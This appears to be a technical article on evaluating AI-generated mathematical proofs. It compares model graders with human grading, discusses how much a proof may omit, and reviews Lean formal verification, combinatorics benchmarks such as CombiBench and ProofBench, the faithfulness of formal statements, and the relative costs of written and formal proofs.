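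Five model graders examine every solution, each for one kind of fault. The table shows how often their verdicts matched human ones on a development set, and how often solutions to the test problems failed, averaged over 29 models:

| Grader | Fault it looks for | Agreement with humans | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A wrong constant or relation | 100% | 57.0% |
| Toy case | A general claim based only on particular examples | 91% | 59.7% |
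| Logical gap | A missing or unjustified step | 96% | 85.0% |
| Approximation | Rounded numbers where the proof needs exact ones | 96% | 26.9% |
| Calculation | Wrong arithmetic, which the grader checks by running code | 71% | 6.8% |

Sheng and colleagues also tried a single grader that judged everything together. It agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions, which supports using separate graders for this kind of problem.

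On average, the models gave the right final answer to 43.0% of the problems, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five graders. The two rates were 71.5% and 6.0% for Grok 3 mini, 62.5% and 8.0% for o1, and 37.0% and 21.0% for o3, which had the best overall score.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test's limits probably caused some of their failures. Reasoning models could write at most 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer only 7.0% of the time under this limit, yet passed all the graders on 43% of a 40-problem sample in another experiment. The limit probably cut many of its solutions short, and an unfinished solution is likely to have a gap. But the limit doesn't explain every failure, since o1's overall score stayed at 8.0% when Sheng and colleagues varied its limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens.

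Requiring a solution to pass every grader also means that a single grader's mistake can reject a sound proof. If five graders each wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, and their mistakes were independent, about 23% of sound proofs would fail. The calculation grader, with only 71% agreement, is the most obvious source of such errors.

The two most common faults in the steps have close equivalents in the coin problem. "I tried ten sequences of moves, and the number of tails was always even" generalises from toy cases, and "By parity, no" has a logical gap. Rounded numbers are rarely an issue in invariant proofs, so a grader could instead check whether the argument covers every kind of move, and a program could recompute the invariant's values at the start and the target. Anyone building these graders would have to measure their accuracy again, especially because model graders have been lenient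 with combinatorial proofs. One grader would still have to read the whole proof, because steps that look sound separately may not fit together.

### How much a proof may leave out

The main objection to this procedure is that mathematicians often leave out routine checks, so a strict grader could take points off a short, sound proof and reward a long one that spells out the obvious. Length is a poor guide to completeness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten correct solutions as far as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

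Petrov and colleagues point out that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, since an expert can fill in steps that a student can't. Stange's own solution to the cup problem takes a paragraph to prove that if n + m = 4, then n − m is even. That much detail is reasonable in a course where students are learning to write proofs, but an olympiad judge probably wouldn't require it.

A mathematician reading a colleague's paper mainly wants to know whether the theorem is true, and can often supply a missing line. In a test, the grader is checking whether the writer has proved the theorem, so the proof has to include that line. Confident wording can't replace it, because models use the same wording for false claims.

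The grading prompt that Petrov and colleagues used is meant to separate minor omissions from serious gaps. A solution loses at most a point for skipping a step that needs little reasoning or work, and it can still count as correct. It counts as incorrect if it calls a step trivial when the step isn't immediately obvious, or if it generalises from a pattern without describing the pattern precisely or proving its properties. The prompt also instructs the grader to assume that a model can't derive any step it skips or calls trivial. This assumption is fairly reasonable because the models had been told to explain every step, but it would be unfair to a writer who had been asked for a short proof.

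For invariant proofs, an omission could be acceptable if it meets three conditions:

1. The answer states the exact claim that it leaves unchecked.
2. It gives the facts that the check needs, so the reader doesn't have to choose a quantity, a set of cases or a construction.
3. A reader at the intended level can finish the check in a line or two, and the claim turns out to be true.

"By parity, no" fails the first condition. "The number of tails stays even" meets the first but not the second, because it gives no reason. "Each move turns over four coins, and four is even, so the number of tails stays even" meets all three. The reader only has to work out that the number of tails changes by 4 − 2k, where k is how many of the four coins showed tails before the move. A grader who hasn't asked for every step should give this answer full marks.

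The third condition requires the grader to do the missing calculation, however routine it looks. The false claim "Each move turns over four coins, so the number of tails stays a multiple of 4" has nearly the same wording and also gives a reason. It fails because the change is again 4 − 2k, which is 2 when k = 1.

The test also gives sensible results on longer proofs. It accepts o1's "one checks" for the chameleon invariant, which followed a list of the changes. It rejects the claim that the chameleons can all become maroon, because the reader has to find the meetings that achieve this. It also rejects GPT-5.5's "standard zig-zag deletion pattern", because the reader has to decide which cells to delete.

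Some cases will remain borderline, since people disagree about what a reader can do in two lines. A grader who is unsure can ask the model to write out the missing step. If it derives 4 − 2k, it could probably have included the step. If it repeats that the claim is clear, or gives a false reason as ChatGPT did, the gap was real. The follow-up tests what the model can do, so the original mark for the written proof should stand either way.

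## What machine-checked proofs settle

If a program checks every step of a proof, nobody has to judge how much the proof may leave out. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can do this for proofs written as code. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a paper on machine discovery in combinatorics, explains that a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is a term, a piece of code that must have that type. A small program called the kernel checks that it does. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

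People and models usually build these terms with commands called tactics instead of writing them by hand. The kernel checks the resulting term, so a faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted.

### An invariant proof in Lean

The robot that moves diagonally on a grid, starting from (0, 0), can never reach (1, 0). This is the whole argument in Lean:

```lean
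def Move (m n m' n' : Int) : Prop :=
  (m' = m + 1 ∨ m' = m - 1) ∧ (n' = n + 1 ∨ n' = n - 1)

inductive Reachable : Int → Int → Prop
  | start : Reachable 0 0
  | step (m n m' n' : Int) :
      Reachable m n → Move m n m' n' → Reachable m' n'

theorem parity_preserved (m n m' n' : Int)
    (move : Move m n m' n') (even : (m + n) % 2 = 0) :
    (m' + n') % 2 = 0 := by
  unfold Move at move
  omega

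theorem always_even (m n : Int) (h : Reachable m n) :
    (m + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  induction h with
  | start => omega
  | step m n m' n' _ move ih =>
      exact parity_preserved m n m' n' move ih

theorem never_reached : ¬ Reachable 1 0 := by
  intro h
  have := always_even 1 0 h
  omega
```

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not", and % 2 gives the remainder on division by 2.

| Part | What the writer has to supply |
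|---|---|
| `Move` | The exact rule for a permitted move from (m, n) to (m′, n′) |
| `Reachable` | The starting position, and the rule that a move from a reachable position leads to another |
| `parity_preserved` | A proof that the sum stays even for every position and every permitted move |
| `always_even` | The value at the start, and the induction from one move to any number of moves |
| `never_reached` | The value at the target, and the contradiction |

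A formal proof can be brief wherever a program can fill in the rest. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves the preservation step in one word. That is even shorter than "by parity", but `omega` must produce a proof for all four directions. If the claim were that the sum stays a multiple of 4, `omega` would fail, because the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives a sum of 2.

Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, called `sorry`. A file with `sorry` in place of the preservation step could still compile, but Lean would warn that the proof is incomplete, and a simple command would show that the final theorem depends on the gap. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) builds proofs from sketches of this kind. One model turns a written proof into a list of lemmas with `sorry` under each, and another tries to prove or disprove them. If it disproves one, the first model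 has to revise the sketch. A false invariant would fail at that point, even if the written proof sounded plausible.

### The chessboard without its colouring

Lean can check a colouring argument, but a person or program has to think of the colouring first. The computer scientist John McCarthy raised this difficulty in a 1964 memo, *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*. He expressed the domino problem, now usually called the mutilated chessboard, as a logical formula and offered it as a challenge to automated provers. The formula describes the squares and how dominoes may cover them, but it doesn't mention colours.

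Mathematicians later proved how hard the problem is for resolution, a rule that underlies many automated provers. One encoding uses a true-or-false variable for each of the 108 places where a domino could lie. Some clauses require that at least one domino covers each square, and others forbid two overlapping dominoes. Resolution derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". If repeated use of the rule leads to an empty clause, no tiling exists.

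Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis published a proof in 2001 that every resolution proof for a 2n × 2n board without two opposite corners has size at least 2^Ω(n), where Ω(n) means at least some fixed positive multiple of n once n is large. The minimum size therefore grows exponentially with the side of the board. Michael Alekhnovich proved a weaker bound of 2^Ω(√n) in a 2004 paper.

A proof method that can count needs only one equation for each square. Each possible domino position has a variable x, which is 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. For each square, the variables for the positions that cover it add up to 1. Subtracting the sum of the white squares' equations from the sum of the black squares' equations gives 0 on the left, because every position covers one square of each colour and so its variable cancels. The right side is 2, because there are two more black squares than white.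 This contradiction takes 4n² − 2 equations, or 62 on the ordinary board. The invariant replaces an exponentially long argument with one whose length is proportional to the board's area.

These bounds apply to resolution and don't show that every short proof needs the colouring. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), Heule, Kiesl and Biere gave short proofs in a stronger logical system using a different idea, which they also had to supply because it isn't in the formula.

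### Combinatorics in Lean

Combinatorics has been a weak subject for formal provers. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO, and the other two were both in combinatorics. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that its prover solved 72 of 85 past IMO problems in algebra and 42 of 55 in number theory, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

One reason is that the statements are hard to write. An algebra problem mostly uses objects already defined in Lean's Mathlib library, whereas a combinatorics problem often has its own board, pieces and rules. CombiBench, a 2025 benchmark distinct from ComBench, contains 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, from school exercises to IMO problems. Most of the IMO-level problems took over three hours each to formalise.

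The published scores come from different subsets of the benchmark. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) left out problems that were incomplete or did not work with its version of Lean. *VERITAS* (2026), a paper on guiding proof search, used only the 55 problems that state a theorem to prove. Wizwand's *Theorem Proving on CombiBench Combinatorics*, a page that collects published scores, credits the DreamProver system with solving 27 problems, or 62.8%, which implies a set of 43.

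| System | Date | Problems solved | Problems in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 30 | 100 |
| DreamProver | April 2026 | 27 | 43 |
| VERITAS with Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 17 | 55 |

The table therefore can't show how fast provers have improved. Much of the success also came on the easier problems. Most of the problems VERITAS solved were exercises from an introductory textbook, although 22 of its 55 came from the IMO or its shortlist. Seed-Prover 1.5's developers found "significant formalization issues" in CombiBench, so some failures may be due to errors in the formal statements.

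Formal proving in other subjects has moved much faster. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests systems on 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialised system called AlephProver had each proved all 100. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 89% of them, but 31% of the CombiBench theorems in the VERITAS experiment. The two tests gave the model different tools, so the subject may not explain the whole gap. Vals AI doesn't list combinatorics among ProofBench's topics, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can formalise an invariant proof about an unfamiliar game.

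Low scores on ProofBench can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting a proof. Nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct.

The strongest olympiad result in Lean comes from Axiom Math's AxiomProver, which produced verified solutions to all six problems of the 2026 IMO. It had already solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom (2026). Lean had checked every step of these solutions, so no panel had to decide whether a gap was minor, but someone still had to read the formal statements.

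### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose someone mistyped the definition of `Move` so that m′ had to equal both m + 1 and m − 1. No move would then be possible. The file would still compile, since a robot that can't move never reaches (1, 0), but it would prove nothing about the original robot.

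*A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024) reports faults in two formal results on olympiad problems that an earlier paper had presented as examples. In one, a mistake in the formal statement made its assumptions contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the proof merely used this one. The other formal statement asked for a proof that one solution exists, although the original problem asked for a proof that there are infinitely many.

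A formal statement can misdescribe a problem and still be true, with almost the same proof. In the blackboard problem from the 2026 IMO, numbers can repeat, so a faithful formal version has to keep track of repeats. If someone represented the board as an ordinary set, 12 and 18 would become a single 6 after one move and the process would stop, whereas the real board would have two 6s and allow one more move. The final number is 6 either way, and the invariant proof still works for sets because repeating an exponent doesn't change the gcd. Lean would accept the proof, and only a reader who compared the statement with the problem would notice that it describes a different process.

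Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns of a high risk of mistakes in statements that nobody has tested by formalising a human solution. Some statements are missing altogether. Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, pointed out that one collection had `sorry` in place of the statement of a 2012 IMO combinatorics problem about a guessing game against a liar. To reduce the risk, Vals AI had Lean experts write the statements for ProofBench, which then went through a second review. Vals AI also checks which axioms each proof relies on, which exposes any use of `sorry`.

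The formal statement can also make the task easier by giving away the answer. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) notes that all five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO asked contestants to determine something. A Lean theorem for such a problem may state the answer and require only a proof that it is right. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on CombiBench comes from problems stated this way. Supplying the answer doesn't make a proof less valid, but it removes part of the original problem. Ten models in ComBench failed to find the answer to Problem 6 of that IMO, 2112, which a system given such a statement would have from the start. In the discussion thread *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), Myers asked whether the company Harmonic had given its system the problems in this form. Myers argued that competing systems should all use the same formal statements so that their results are easier to compare.

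### Whether the explanation matches the proof

A model may give a reader both an explanation in words and a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel checks only the proof. If the explanation describes a different argument, it could be wrong even though the theorem is proved.

A later revision of the study by Yousefzadeh and colleagues measured the match for OpenAI's o3-mini. They had broken the proofs of 13 IMO problems into 1,329 lemmas and gave the model each lemma's formal statement. It had to explain its approach and write a Lean proof, with up to ten rounds of automatic error messages. People then compared the two versions:

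| Result | Share of lemmas |
|---|---|
| Correct proof in words | 75.5% |
| Correct proof in Lean | 23.8% |
| Same approach in both | 96.4% |

The two versions followed different approaches for about 48 lemmas, all from three of the 13 problems. This count includes Lean proofs that failed, so it doesn't measure how often a verified proof came with an explanation that described a different approach. All the lemmas were in algebra and number theory, and o3-mini is an early 2025 model, so the rate may be quite different for combinatorics or for current models.

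The gap between correct proofs in words and correct proofs in Lean was much larger. For at least half of the lemmas, o3-mini had a correct proof in words but none in Lean. Most failed Lean proofs contained minor errors, such as giving a theorem the wrong arguments, and only about a fifth of all attempts took a wrong approach. A model's failure to formalise its proof was therefore weak evidence that the proof was wrong.

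Explanation and proof can also differ when people write the explanation. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) presents three theorems in combinatorics, all verified in Lean. AxiomProver received only the theorems, stated in words, and wrote both the formal statements and the formal proofs. The human mathematicians wrote the paper, and they warn that the formal proofs may not resemble the ones in it. If AxiomProver stated the theorems correctly, the Lean files support them, but the files don't certify each step of the paper's argument.

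Formalising a written proof step by step tests its argument and can find gaps that expert readers missed. An earlier paper reported that GPT-4 could write a correct proof of a 2022 IMO problem, but when Yousefzadeh and colleagues formalised the problem, they found that the written proof lacked a crucial step. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes a case from October 2026 in which engineers formalising a published proof about finite groups found counterexamples to one of its assertions, though other proofs of the theorem remained valid. The same list includes results that Lean verified "assuming existing literature", which means the formal proof takes some published theorems as given. If one of those theorems were false, Lean's kernel would not detect it.

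### Cost and coverage

Formal proofs used to be far more expensive than written ones. Seed-Prover 1.5's developers put the cost of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof at about 500 TPU-days per problem on a set of Putnam problems, meaning the work of one of Google's AI chips for 500 days. By October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $0.56 per problem on ProofBench. Four slightly older models appear both there and in Cline's test of written proofs at the 2026 IMO, which allows a rough comparison:

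| Model | Written proofs, IMO 2026 | Cost per problem | Formal proofs, ProofBench | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 42 points | $0.54 | 83% | $1.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 of 42 points | $2.87 | 95% | $5.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 of 42 points | $0.86 | 87% | $1.65 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 of 42 points | $0.18 | 22% | $0.09 |

For the first three models, a formal attempt cost about two to three times as much as a written one, but the problems were different, so these ratios are only a rough guide. Marking also adds to the cost of written proofs. In Cline's test, two models marked each proof and a third settled disagreements. The kernel checks a formal proof automatically, and its result doesn't need a second check.

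Some proofs cost far more than average. AlephProver needed $113 for one ProofBench problem, compared with an average of $9.35. Combinatorial arguments that are short on paper can also become long in Lean. Problem A3 of the 2025 Putnam is a game in which two players take turns to change one digit of a string of 0s, 1s and 2s by 1, without repeating a string. The string starts as all 0s, and a player who can't move loses. The second player can always win by changing the first non-zero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This strategy divides all the strings except the starting one into pairs. After each of the second player's turns, the players have used either both strings of a pair or neither, so whenever the first player makes a new string, its partner is still available.

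That argument fits in a paragraph, but AxiomProver's formal solution has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the solution took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens to produce. Another solution, whose argument looks obvious on paper, took 518 minutes and is 2,054 lines long, according to Axiom.

Proof grading still covers more combinatorics than machine checking, because a grader can read any problem in its original wording. Grading also takes preparation, such as the rubrics and checking programs that Zhang and colleagues needed for ComBench. But a mistake in a rubric may change a score by only a few points, whereas a mistake in a formal statement can make the whole proof irrelevant.

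For an invariant proof, a grader could formalise only the preservation step, which is the part that models most often assert without proof. In the robot example, the definition of `Move` and the theorem `parity_preserved` together take seven lines. A person would compare those lines with the rules of the problem, and Lean would check that every move preserves parity. The grader could then read the rest of the proof in words.
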